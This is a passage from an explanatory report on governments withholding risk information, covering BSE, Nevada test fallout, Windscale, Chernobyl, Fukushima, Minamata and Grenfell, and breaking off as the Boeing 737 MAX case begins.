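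The agency's later record is mixed. In 2010, a new government moved nutrition policy in England and some responsibility for labelling to other departments. In January 2013, the Irish food safety authority, rather than the British one, revealed that some beefburgers on sale in both countries contained horsemeat. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the division of responsibilities had caused confusion. Even so, in the agency's surveys in the early 2020s, roughly seven or eight in ten respondents who knew something about it said they trusted it to do its job.

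Other parts of government seem to have learned less. In 2001, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a pathologist who had sat on the inquiry, feared that its report would become a "£26m doorstop", Just Food reported. He said that the task force handling that year's foot and mouth epidemic had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations.

### Would candour have saved lives?

Earlier candour could not have helped people who ate infected beef before BSE was identified in November 1986. Cattle incubate the disease for years, so infected animals were entering the food supply well before then. The advisers thought in 1996 that the first ten patients had probably been infected before the organ ban of November 1989.

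The case for candour is stronger for the period between those dates. If vets had known about BSE in early 1987, the ministry might have traced and banned the feed sooner. More than 20 months passed between ministers learning of their civil servants' worries and the organ ban taking effect. Public concern in 1988 might have shortened that delay, during which the number of infected cattle was rising and people were still eating the most dangerous tissues. Any avoidable deaths probably came mostly from exposure in this period, though nobody can say how many there were.

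After the ban, a warning could have led shoppers to avoid cheap burgers and pies, and might have led slaughterhouse workers to remove spinal cord more carefully. In 1996, the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that people had eaten about 446,000 infected cattle before the organ ban and 283,000 between the ban and the end of 1995. If every infected animal had been equally dangerous, the later ones would account for 39% of the exposure, or about 70 of the 178 deaths. That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because slaughterhouses removed most of the dangerous tissue from the later animals, even if they did it badly. A warning also would not have stopped everyone from eating beef.

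Candour would probably have saved some of the people who died, but not most of them. But officials in 1990 could not know that the final toll would be 178. As late as 2000, serious estimates of future deaths ran to more than 100,000. The officials' decision to leave out the warning about "extremely serious" consequences looks worse against those estimates than against the number who eventually died.

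### Did the affair turn people against genetically modified food?

Commentators often blame BSE for Europe's hostility to genetically modified (GM) food. They argue that people who had heard officials vouch for beef did not believe official assurances about GM crops.

The timing only partly supports this. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in February 1996, a month before the BSE announcement, and it continued to sell well afterwards. Most British people with a settled view still supported GM food in that autumn's Eurobarometer survey, but support had fallen sharply by 1999. In between, American producers had shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it, and the scientist Arpad Pusztai had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. BSE may have made the public readier to believe the worst in these disputes,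 but it did not immediately turn them against GM food.

Comparing countries weakens the theory further. In 1997, more than a million Austrians signed a petition against GM food, over four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. Portugal had one of Europe's worst BSE epidemics after Britain's, yet its people were among the more favourable to GM food in surveys at the time.

Claire Marris and colleagues ran focus groups on GM crops in five European countries and published the results in 2001. Participants often brought up BSE, but as a typical example of how governments and companies behave rather than as the event that had destroyed their trust. They also asked who would benefit from GM crops and who would be responsible if something went wrong, questions that more candour about the safety of beef would not have answered.

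## What happened when governments hid nuclear risks?

Anyone with a Geiger counter can detect heavy radioactive fallout within minutes of its landing, whereas nobody in 1990 could test a beefburger for BSE. Officials in the best-known nuclear cases therefore had readings, forecasts or a technical report almost from the start, but they were less sure what these meant for people's health.

Scientists measure people's radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv). Natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays give the average person about 2 or 3 mSv a year, while several thousand mSv at once can kill within weeks. Lower doses mainly raise the chance of cancer years later, usually by too little for the extra cases to stand out among those that would have occurred anyway. Researchers therefore calculate most death tolls for fallout instead of counting victims, and the results have wide margins of error.

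### Fallout from the Nevada tests

At 5.05 a.m. on 19 May 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) exploded a bomb called Harry, about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on a tower in Nevada. *Allen v. United States* (1984), a ruling by the federal district court in Utah on claims by people who lived downwind, gives the fullest account of that morning. In St George, a Utah town about 135 miles away, the AEC's monitor, Frank Butrico, learned that fallout was coming only when his instrument registered it at 8.50. By 9.30, the needle had gone off the scale, meaning more than 350 milliroentgens an hour. An hour outdoors at that rate gives a person roughly as much radiation as a year of natural exposure.

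Butrico phoned the test site twice, but the official there had hardly any plan. The mayor arranged a radio announcement telling people to go indoors, which probably went out at about 10.15, and nobody warned the towns further east. When Butrico found high readings in his own hair, test site officials agreed that he should shower and advised him to buy new clothes and throw away the old ones. Nobody suggested that the town's 4,500 residents do the same. Butrico testified that he should have passed the advice on, although he doubted that many people would have heard or followed it.

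The AEC was much more reassuring in public. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016), a history of the Harry test, reports that Butrico had instructions to tell local people that radioactivity was "a little above normal" but not harmful. The AEC also made a film with a section titled "St. George, Utah: Fallout's Nothing to Worry About!"

In 1954, an AEC committee concluded that the public had not been "adequately informed of the extent and nature of the hazard". The AEC then organised more lectures and printed more pamphlets. In a 1955 pamphlet, it explained that washing and changing clothes could reduce exposure, but advised, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The pamphlet did not mention cancer, although doctors were already tracking leukaemia among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It told readers who thought they had been in fallout to contact the monitors,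 but gave no telephone number.

Some defenders of the tests were more open about the risk. In 1957, the cancer specialist Shields Warren argued that the need for testing outweighed the risk from fallout. Because he admitted there was a risk, people could debate whether the tests justified it.

The AEC's motives are better documented here than in the film warnings alone. Three days after Harry, AEC commissioner Eugene Zuckert warned at a meeting that, in the public's current mood, a single "illogical and unforeseeable incident" could end testing in the United States. Eisenbud noted that Kodak told Zuckert in 1953 that the tests had cost it at least $276,701 since the start of 1951. The AEC therefore had a figure for the damage to film when it had hardly looked for iodine in milk.

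The failure to look was partly deliberate. The trial judge found that test staff had decided not to sample milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern", and an appeal judge later called that finding fully supported by the evidence. This makes it less likely that the Public Health Service used a shop-bought carton out of carelessness, though different people may have made the two decisions.

Wald explained that film companies that received a warning could store contaminated materials for a few months until the radioactivity dropped. With a similar warning, families could have switched to powdered or tinned milk for a few weeks, because iodine-131, the main danger in milk, loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

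People in southern Utah suspected the tests early on, partly because their animals were dying. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* reports that 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died in the spring and summer of 1953. One government veterinarian wrote that radiation had at least contributed to the deaths, but the AEC ruled it out in a formal report in January 1954. Ranchers sued, and in *Bulloch v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 1956), Judge Sherman Christensen accepted that the government could be liable for failing to warn herders but decided that radiation had not killed the sheep. In 1982, the same judge ruled that officials had deceived his court and suppressed data from experiments on sheep at Hanford. An appeals court overturned the 1982 ruling.

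Evidence of harm to people took longer to come out. Joseph Lyon, a researcher at the University of Utah, told the Senate in 1997 that by 1964 a government scientist had found three times the usual rate of leukaemia among young people in two Utah counties. Lyon said that officials withheld the study after a meeting at the White House and published a more reassuring one on thyroid disease. He did not know about the leukaemia study when he did similar work in the late 1970s and got a similar result. His account of the White House meeting is second-hand, but the unpublished study existed. After hearings in 1979, a House subcommittee reported in 1980 that the government had known about the health hazards and failed to protect people.

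Nearly 1,200 people joined the Allen lawsuit, and the court tried 24 of their claims as test cases. In 1984, Judge Bruce Jenkins found for nine of the claimants and against 14. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed the nine awards in *Allen v. United States* (1987) without disputing the facts. American law bars suits against the government over decisions left to officials' discretion, even when they abuse it. Congress had told the AEC to protect health but had not specified how, and the claimants could not name a specific rule on warnings that its staff had broken. The judges thought the government probably could have made better plans, but that did not make it liable. The ruling therefore left an agency with a vague duty to warn safer in court than one with a precise duty.

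Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, mainly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power stations. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors. The weapons programme, which by then tested bombs underground, went to a different agency and later to the Department of Energy, so people near the test site still had no independent regulator.

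Congress apologised to people living downwind of nuclear tests in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. Those who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed one of the listed diseases could claim $50,000 without proving that fallout was the cause. The programme, which also covered uranium workers and people who took part in the tests, paid more than $2.6 billion before it lapsed in June 2024. In July 2025, Congress revived it and raised the payment to $100,000. The extension covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, and people in several other states who lived near waste from the wartime bomb project. Because claimants do not have to prove the cause, the number of payments does not show how many people fallout harmed.

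The harm was probably large in total but spread very thinly across the population. The National Cancer Institute's press release *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997) reported that Americans were exposed to radioactive iodine for about two months after each of 90 tests, in doses that depended on their age, location and diet, particularly how much milk they drank. The institute estimated 10,000 to 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer nationwide, which is usually curable. For leukaemia, a larger Utah study that Lyon co-wrote in 1990 found only a weak overall link with dose, which was strongest among people who had been young and heavily exposed.

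Some popular beliefs went well beyond this evidence. In 1954, John Wayne and 219 others made a film near St George, and 91 of them later developed cancer. Many people took this as proof that the fallout had caused the cancers. But Good points out that 38% to 44% of people get cancer in their lifetimes, so the group's 41% was about normal.

### The Windscale fire

In 1962, the Public Health Service scientist Arthur Wolff calculated that milk produced around Cedar City, Utah, in May 1953 would have contained about as much radioactive iodine as milk near Windscale, England, in October 1957. Nobody in Utah was looking for the iodine, whereas the British authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres and had the milk poured away.

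Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. On 10 October 1957, workers discovered that fuel in one of them was on fire, and they put it out with water the next day. According to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, filters at the top of the chimney trapped roughly 90% of the radioactive material, though engineers had mocked them as an expensive delay. The magazine also reports that milk was quietly disposed of and that many residents did not know about the fire, but national newspapers reported the milk ban within days.

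Sir William Penney, who had led Britain's work on the atomic bomb, chaired an inquiry into the cause of the fire. His committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on 26 October. It found that operators had heated the reactor a second time too soon and too fast, but that they had poor instruments and no adequate instructions for the procedure. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not publish the report. Instead, the government issued a White Paper on 8 November that summarised the findings but put more of the blame on the operators' judgement. The White Paper also reported medical advice that the fire was most unlikely to have harmed anyone.

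Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information again, which American law had largely forbidden since 1946. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on his correspondence, he wrote to President Eisenhower and the secretary of state on 10 October, the day the workers found the fire. He was in Washington from 23 to 25 October, according to a second State Department note, for talks that covered the exchange of weapons information. Penney's report was ready the day after the talks ended. Macmillan wrote in his diary that publishing it as it stood might jeopardise Congress's agreement to the president's proposal.

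Macmillan had the report, chose to withhold it and wrote down why, so this was a strategic silence. He may also have wanted to protect public confidence in the nuclear industry. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio report, describes papers in which Macmillan ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage that confidence.

The public learned of this in January 1988, when the government opened its papers under the rule that kept most official records closed for 30 years. Macmillan had died a year earlier. The energy minister Michael Spicer told MPs that the papers contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). He was partly right, because historians and scientists had pieced much of it together by then. But in a reply recorded in Hansard that month, Margaret Thatcher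 acknowledged that the government was still withholding some of the papers, and she declined to list them.

In one sense, the silence achieved its aim. In June 1958, the US secretary of state told Macmillan that the changes to American law then going through Congress were satisfactory, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and the two countries signed their agreement in July. Nobody knows whether publishing the findings would have stopped either. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, six days before the workers found the fire, had given Washington its own strong reason to cooperate. The operators at Windscale took much of the blame, because for three decades the public could not read the findings that would have spread it more widely.

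Parliament passed a law in 1959 that required commercial reactors to have a licence and led to a nuclear inspectorate. The law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, including Windscale.

Officials published no estimate of deaths from the Windscale fire until the early 1980s. The environmental group Bellona gives the official figure as 32 deaths and at least 260 cancers, and reports that some independent experts put the deaths above 1,000. The toll was hard to estimate partly because the fire also released polonium, which Windscale made for bomb triggers, and the first official estimate left it out. In 2007, scientists recalculated the release and estimated that it caused about 240 cancers in total. A later study of people who had been children in the most contaminated parts of north-west England found no clear excess of thyroid cancer. The true toll could be in the dozens, but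 it is too small to detect in health records.

### Chernobyl in the Soviet Union

In 1983, Soviet engineers starting up a Chernobyl-type reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should reduce the power, could briefly increase it. The designers told other power stations that they would correct this dangerous fault but did not, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. On 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency button that inserted the rods, and the reactor exploded.

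In the first hours after the explosion, the plant's managers told Moscow the reactor was intact. By that evening, government experts at the site knew it was not, and instruments in Pripyat, the nearby town of about 49,000 people, showed rising radiation. Buses began to evacuate Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. Officials told residents to pack for three days, but the residents never moved back.

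The rest of the Soviet Union heard nothing until the following evening. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own. They then found fallout elsewhere in Sweden, worked out from the winds that it had come from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow for an explanation. At nine that evening, Soviet television broadcast a few sentences announcing an accident and promising help for those affected. Kyiv held its May Day parade three days later, although radiation in the city was rising.

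Minutes of a Politburo meeting on 29 April, which became public after the Soviet Union collapsed, record the leaders approving separate statements for Soviet citizens, allied governments and the West. In June, a department of the health ministry ordered staff to keep information about patients and radiation doses secret. These papers prove that officials chose what to tell different audiences, but are weaker evidence of why. Officials talked of preventing panic. They may also have kept quiet out of habit, since the state did not admit to a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals until 1989. The confusion of the first night explains only several hours of a delay that lasted almost three days.

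In August 1986, a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed and surprisingly open account of the Chernobyl accident. It mostly blamed the operators, and the experts largely accepted this. They revised their view in 1992, after learning more about the design fault in the control rods. The Swedes had exposed the accident within days because radioactive material reached their country, but the design fault stayed hidden in Soviet files for years.

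The silence did the most harm by leaving local people, including many children, to drink contaminated milk in the days when it was most radioactive. By 2015, doctors had diagnosed about 19,000 thyroid cancers in people from the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. The UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes roughly a quarter of these to the accident, with considerable uncertainty. Few of the patients have died. A quick warning about milk would have prevented many of the cancers the accident caused.

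The explosion at Chernobyl and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within a few months. In 2005, a group of UN agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die of cancers caused by the radiation. Another estimate was about 16,000 such cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Many people believe Chernobyl killed hundreds of thousands, far more than either estimate. The authorities moved about 116,000 people in 1986 and more than 200,000 in later years.

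Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to quickly notify other countries of any nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border, but does not require it to tell its own citizens.

### Chernobyl in France

The Chernobyl cloud reached France at the end of April 1986, and the government's radiation service, the SCPRI, measured it. On 1 May, its director, Pierre Pellerin, announced in a notice that radioactivity in the air had risen across the country, but not enough to affect public health. Schmitt (2006) defends the service in *Le « nuage » de Tchernobyl se serait arrêté aux frontières*, stressing that it gave its measurements to the authorities and the media daily, and that other government laboratories were also taking them.

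The agriculture ministry went further than Pellerin. On 6 May, it announced that France's distance from Chernobyl had left its territory "totally spared" by the fallout. Belbéoch and Belbéoch (1993), in *Tchernobyl une catastrophe*, quote this release and joke that the situation in the SCPRI's daily bulletins went from normal to back to normal without ever having been abnormal. A television forecaster had already put a stop sign on the French border on her weather map. The French still often recall that the government claimed the cloud had stopped at the border, which is a fair summary of the ministry's release but not of Pellerin's notice.

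The reassurance became hard to sustain when West Germany and Italy restricted the sale of fresh vegetables and milk, and French newspapers began asking why France had not. Within a week of the ministry's release, Pellerin had presented readings on television that contradicted it. People angered by the affair founded an independent laboratory, the CRIIRAD, which spent years mapping the fallout and found places in eastern France and Corsica where it was far higher than the official averages suggested.

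No document has come to light in which a French official gives a reason for playing down the cloud. Critics can suggest an obvious motive, since France was building nuclear power stations faster than any other Western country. Science (2006) quoted Marcel Boiteux, a former head of the state electricity company that owned the reactors, as believing that at worst Pellerin had wanted to avoid panic. Boiteux's opinion is weak evidence, given his former job and the fact that he was defending Pellerin. The agriculture ministry's release is a clear reassurance, but the service's own conduct is closer to a scientific disagreement about how much radiation warranted a warning.

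The courts never reached a verdict on it. An investigating judge, Marie-Odile Bertella-Geffroy, opened an inquiry in 2001 after complaints from thyroid patients and campaigners, and in 2006 she placed Pellerin under formal investigation for aggravated deception. Pratiques' *La santé, une affaire collective*, which is sympathetic to the patients, reports that she relied on similar rates of thyroid cancer in the most exposed parts of France and in some parts of Ukraine. The appeal court suspended her in March 2011, then heard Pellerin's case behind closed doors, with the prosecution service on his side, and dismissed it later that year. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le nuage s'évapore en un non-lieu* quotes the patients' lawyer as saying the decision would leave a bitter taste. France's highest court upheld the dismissal in 2012.

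According to Enerzine, an energy news site, the investigation could not establish a link between the cloud and the rise in thyroid cancers. A link was hard to establish partly because most people in France received a low dose from Chernobyl in 1986, well under 1 mSv. In 2000, two French public health institutes estimated that the fallout would cause between 7 and 55 extra thyroid cancers by 2015 among people who had been children in eastern France, in addition to the roughly 900 expected anyway. No court could tell which patients had cancer because of the fallout, and the institutes thought the real number of extra cases might be zero. The rate of diagnosed thyroid cancer had also begun rising before 1986, and it rose in countries that the cloud missed, mainly because doctors were getting better at finding small tumours.

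Pellerin won some cases of his own. French courts convicted the Green politician Noël Mamère for saying on television in 1999 that Pellerin had kept telling people the cloud had not crossed the border. In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated Mamère's freedom of expression.

The French parliament passed a law on nuclear transparency on 13 June 2006. It made the nuclear safety authority independent of ministers and gave everyone the right to obtain information about radiation risks directly from the operators of nuclear sites. It also gave the public two years to challenge certain nuclear decisions in court. The Conseil d'Etat (2012) ruled on one such challenge, brought by campaign groups and residents against the dismantling of a plutonium workshop in southern France. The law came 20 years after Chernobyl, which was only one of several reasons for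 it.

### Fukushima

For decades, Japanese officials and electricity companies told the towns around nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission later found that by 2006 the agency and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all electricity there. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but it treated the figure as hypothetical and did not give it to the agency until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height hit the plant, and three reactors melted down.

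The promise of absolute safety made it awkward to add safeguards, because doing so implied that the plants had not been safe before. In 2006, a separate government commission wanted to bring Japan's emergency zones into line with international standards. Emails released in 2012 show that the agency asked it to drop the idea because the change could make residents anxious. When the accident happened, many towns had no plan for evacuating beyond ten kilometres.

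During the accident, officials held back forecasts made by SPEEDI, a government computer system that predicted where radiation would spread. The earthquake had knocked out the instruments for measuring the release, so staff entered an assumed amount. The resulting maps could show the plume's likely direction but not how large a dose people would get. The government published the first map on 23 March and most of the rest from late April. Meanwhile, thousands of people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to a district in the plume's path and stayed there for several days. The science ministry had sent forecasts to the US military on 14 March, so the military, like the American film manufacturers, got the information before the people living under the plume.

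Officials have given two reasons for delaying publication of the forecasts. Some said the forecasts were too unreliable to publish without measurements of the release. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, admitted in May 2011 that the government had also feared causing panic. The official investigations disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Parliament's commission thought the forecasts were too uncertain to guide the first evacuations, while an inquiry appointed by the cabinet thought that knowing the likely direction could have helped people choose a safer route. Officials could have published the maps with a warning about what the forecasts left out.

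Officials and TEPCO were also careful about the word "meltdown". On 12 March 2011, an agency spokesman told reporters that the core of one reactor might be melting. The agency soon replaced him, and his successors spoke of damage to the fuel. TEPCO did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. In 2016, lawyers hired by TEPCO to investigate reported that its president at the time, Masataka Shimizu, had told staff on 14 March 2011 not to use the word. The lawyers thought he had probably believed that the prime minister's office wanted this, but the prime minister and chief cabinet secretary of the day both denied giving that instruction. TEPCO's president in 2016 called the episode a cover-up. The spokesman's replacement and the change of vocabulary suggest that the government also discouraged the word, but they are weaker evidence than a written order would be.

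In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" and that it resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). In the English version of the commission's report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "made in Japan" and linked it to habits such as deference to authority. Some scholars objected that blaming a national culture excuses the individuals responsible. The commission's evidence of collusion does not depend on the cultural explanation.

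In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new law also restricts officials from moving between the regulator and bodies that promote the industry.

At the peak of the evacuation, more than 160,000 people had left their homes, under orders or by choice, and the disruption contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people. The radiation did much less harm than many people feared. The UN's scientific committee estimated in 2021 that adults from the evacuated towns received average doses of less than 6 mSv in the first year, about as much as two years of natural exposure, and found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation. In 2018, the Japanese government accepted that one plant worker's fatal lung cancer was related to radiation, under compensation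 rules that do not require scientific proof. Screening has found thyroid cancer in more than 300 people who were children or teenagers in Fukushima at the time. Some researchers still suspect radiation, but the UN committee thinks the most likely explanation is that sensitive ultrasound scans of hundreds of thousands of healthy young people picked up tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

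## What happened when officials protected manufacturers?

Japan's nuclear regulators helped an electricity company by asking too little of it before Fukushima. In three other cases, official silence benefited manufacturers: a chemical company in Japan, the makers of cladding panels in Britain, and Boeing in the United States. This does not prove that officials meant to protect the companies, and the evidence of intent varies a lot between cases.

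### Minamata

From the 1930s, a factory in Minamata, a town in south-western Japan, used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics. The factory's waste water carried some of the mercury into the sea as methylmercury, which builds up in fish and damages the brains and nerves of people who eat them. By the 1950s the factory's owner, Chisso, was Japan's largest producer of acetaldehyde and the town's main employer.

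On 1 May 1956, a doctor at the factory told the local health centre about patients with an unexplained brain disorder. The disorder numbed patients' hands and feet, narrowed their field of vision, and left them unable to coordinate their movements. *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture* (2004), a case report in the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law, reports that by January 1957 doctors had identified 54 patients, 17 of whom had died, and the authorities had provisionally blamed contaminated fish and shellfish. Kumamoto prefecture asked people not to eat fish from the bay but did not ban fishing.

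Officials therefore warned people about the fish fairly early, but they were much slower to say where the poison came from. In 1958, the health ministry said it probably came from a factory in the town. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which promoted Japanese industry, asked the health ministry not to say anything definite until somebody had identified the substance. Yoshinaga and McCormack, in *Minamata* (2004), quote a newspaper's harsher version, in which MITI told the health ministry that it must not find that Chisso's waste was the cause. If the milder version is accurate, MITI's request was scientifically reasonable in 1958.

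It lost that excuse in July 1959, when researchers at Kumamoto University announced that organic mercury was responsible. Chisso's own doctors gave the factory's waste to cats, which developed the disease and died, and the company kept the result secret. In November, an advisory body to the health ministry agreed with the university. The ministry then dissolved the subcommittee that had been studying the disease. MITI did tell Chisso to close a drain and install treatment equipment quickly. The press reported that the new equipment would purify the water, but its designers had not meant it to remove mercury. Chisso also agreed to pay victims, and the protests died down.

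The university's finding was public, so anyone in Minamata could have heard that mercury from the factory might be to blame. The government withheld official confirmation, which would have made it much harder to let the factory keep operating. Chisso's acetaldehyde output peaked in 1960. In 1965, doctors found the same disease in Niigata, hundreds of kilometres away, where another manufacturer, Showa Denko, had been using the same process. The government finally named the two companies' mercury as the cause in September 1968, four months after Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde in Minamata. Japanese manufacturers were by then switching to a process that needed no mercury, so the announcement threatened very little production.

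In *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems* (2006), Japan's Ministry of the Environment said that the government should have recognised Chisso as the likely source by about November 1959, and that policymakers had "probably" worried about harming the local economy and Japan's rapid growth. A different ministry made this guess about the motive almost 50 years later, so it is weaker evidence than a record from the people involved. But it carries some weight because governments don't often volunteer guesses that discredit them.

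Former residents of the area sued the state and the prefecture in 1982. They lost in 1994, won on appeal, and won again in October 2004, when the Supreme Court held both authorities liable for harm from January 1960 onwards. It was the court's first judgment on the government's responsibility for the disease, according to The Japan Times' *Top court holds state to account for Minamata* (2004). The court reasoned that by the end of November 1959 the state knew many people were ill or dead, could have recognised that the factory's mercury was very probably the cause, and could have measured the mercury in the waste. The trade minister had the legal power to order Chisso to improve its waste treatment or suspend the process. The judges ruled that by the end of December his failure to use this power was so unreasonable that it was illegal.

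The American appeal court in the Nevada fallout case had taken almost the opposite view, that officials' discretion protected the government even if they abused it. But the Japanese judges were ruling on a failure to regulate, and did not have to decide whether anyone had meant to mislead the public.

Nobody knows how many people the mercury harmed. By 2004, officials had recognised 2,955 patients in the two outbreaks and refused to recognise 16,289 others. They had used strict criteria since 1977, which *Minamata at 50*, an article critical of the government, attributes to fear of the cost of compensation. According to Pollution Solutions, about 11,000 people received relief under a 1995 political settlement, and about 65,000 applied under a 2009 law. Some of those applicants may not have had the disease, so the true number of victims probably lies between the official count and the total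 of all these groups.

The 2009 law also required the government to assess the health effects promptly. Seventeen years later, the environment ministry was planning its first survey of coastal residents under that law, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026). Jiji Press also reported that victims' groups wanted the survey cancelled because the ministry would tell people about brain abnormalities without determining whether they might have Minamata disease.

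### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower in aluminium composite material (ACM), panels with two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Government researchers had set fire to a wall of similar panels in a 2001 test.

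The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former state laboratory, ran the test for the department in charge of building regulations. According to the public Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the wall exceeded the test's temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes, the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig. Staff put out the fire and stopped the test in under six minutes.

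The panel had nevertheless earned a "Class 0" surface rating, which official guidance accepted for cladding on tall buildings. The rating was based on tests of small samples that mainly measured how flames spread across the surface, and the aluminium hid the plastic behind it. A builder could therefore follow the guidance and still cover a tower in highly combustible panels. BRE also tested 11 products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four achieved it. The other seven failed, but neither BRE nor the department told their manufacturers or reported them to trading standards, and nobody informed ministers.

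In September 2002, BRE reported to the department that the panel, which it called an "aluminium sheet", was one of the worst performers in some of the tests, and that the guidance might need further consideration. Two of its scientists later told the inquiry they had understood that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings, but BRE never formally gave the department that opinion. Dezeen's *UK government told Grenfell cladding was dangerous 15 years before fire* reports that the department did not publish the results, and that the public learned of them only through a leak to the BBC in 2021.

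Anthony Burd, the official who had overseen the research, denied a cover-up when he gave evidence in 2022. *Grenfell Inquiry Update*, Levin's column for a fire safety journal, reports that Burd could see why people might suspect one. He said he had not realised the results were unpublished and agreed they should have been published. He thought industry groups would have received the data in a generic form. His colleague Brian Martin said the tests "just got missed", according to Building Design's *Senior civil servant responsible for building fire safety*.

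Burd also said that when he joined in 1998, more than 40 people worked on building regulations, about a third of them technical specialists. When he left in 2013, there were 28, including five specialists. The cuts may explain why nobody returned to the tests later, but they are a weaker excuse for 2002, when Burd and Martin were both working on the subject.

In its final report in 2024, the inquiry considered whether officials had failed to read the results carefully, had failed to grasp how serious they were, or had understood and suppressed them. It found no evidence of deliberate suppression and concluded that the department had shelved the results and then forgotten them. It thought this fitted with the failure of Martin and a BRE scientist to mention the tests at a meeting about Grenfell's cladding in June 2017. Their silence is weak support, because people who were hiding the tests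 would not have mentioned them either. But without evidence that officials chose to suppress the results, the 2001 tests are best classed as neglect.

Other episodes look more deliberate. In April 1991, fire spread all the way up Knowsley Heights, a tower near Liverpool whose combustible cladding the government had helped to fund. Days later, an official wrote that the department's press office had asked colleagues to "play down the issue of the fire". Other blocks were getting similar cladding at the time. The inquiry found the request difficult to understand, but the journalist Peter Apps, writing in UnHerd (2024), thought the authorities had simply wanted to avoid embarrassment.

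In 1999, a cladding fire at Garnock Court in Scotland killed a man. BRE told the local council that the panels had almost certainly never met Class 0, but left this finding out of its report to the department. The inquiry thought that somebody had probably removed the references to Class 0 on purpose, but could not discover who or why. A committee of MPs recommended that cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. The officials who drafted the minister's reply did not tell him the full extent of this recommendation, and the department kept Class 0 in its guidance.

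The strongest evidence of deliberate silence concerns Lakanal House, a London block where six people died in a fire in 2009. Apps reports that the fire brigade recommended warning other housing providers about the panels on the building. No public warning followed, and officials wrote to each other about the need to avoid "setting the hares running". The phrase is evidence of a choice and of something close to a motive. Nobody has found such evidence for the 2001 tests. Apps cites this history in arguing for a duty of candour, a legal obligation on officials to volunteer the truth.

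The department also had a general reason not to look for problems, because officials were expected to avoid making new rules and a danger they found might require one. Inside Housing's *'Complacent' government 'well aware' of cladding risks before Grenfell fire* reports the inquiry's finding that the department knew of the danger by 2016, but that its enthusiasm for deregulation led it to ignore or delay matters of life and death. Lord Pickles, a former housing secretary, insisted that fire safety guidance had been exempt from the drive to cut rules. The inquiry rejected his evidence because his own officials and documents from the time contradicted it.

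An earlier decision had also suited manufacturers. When Britain adopted European fire ratings in 2002, the department had to choose which one would count as equivalent to Class 0. In a study half funded by industry, researchers tested 35 Class 0 products. Ten met one of the two strictest European ratings, 21 met the next one down, and four did worse. The researchers warned that a stricter rating would severely limit the materials available to builders, and the department chose the more lenient one. The inquiry thought a stricter choice might have caused losses to the construction industry. The department published this decision rather than staying silent about it, but the decision kept a large market open.

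The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers that sold the cladding and insulation, and called it a very significant reason why dangerous materials were on the tower. This dishonesty made independent test results even more valuable to the people choosing cladding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if this happened, and Boeing started to redesign the software.

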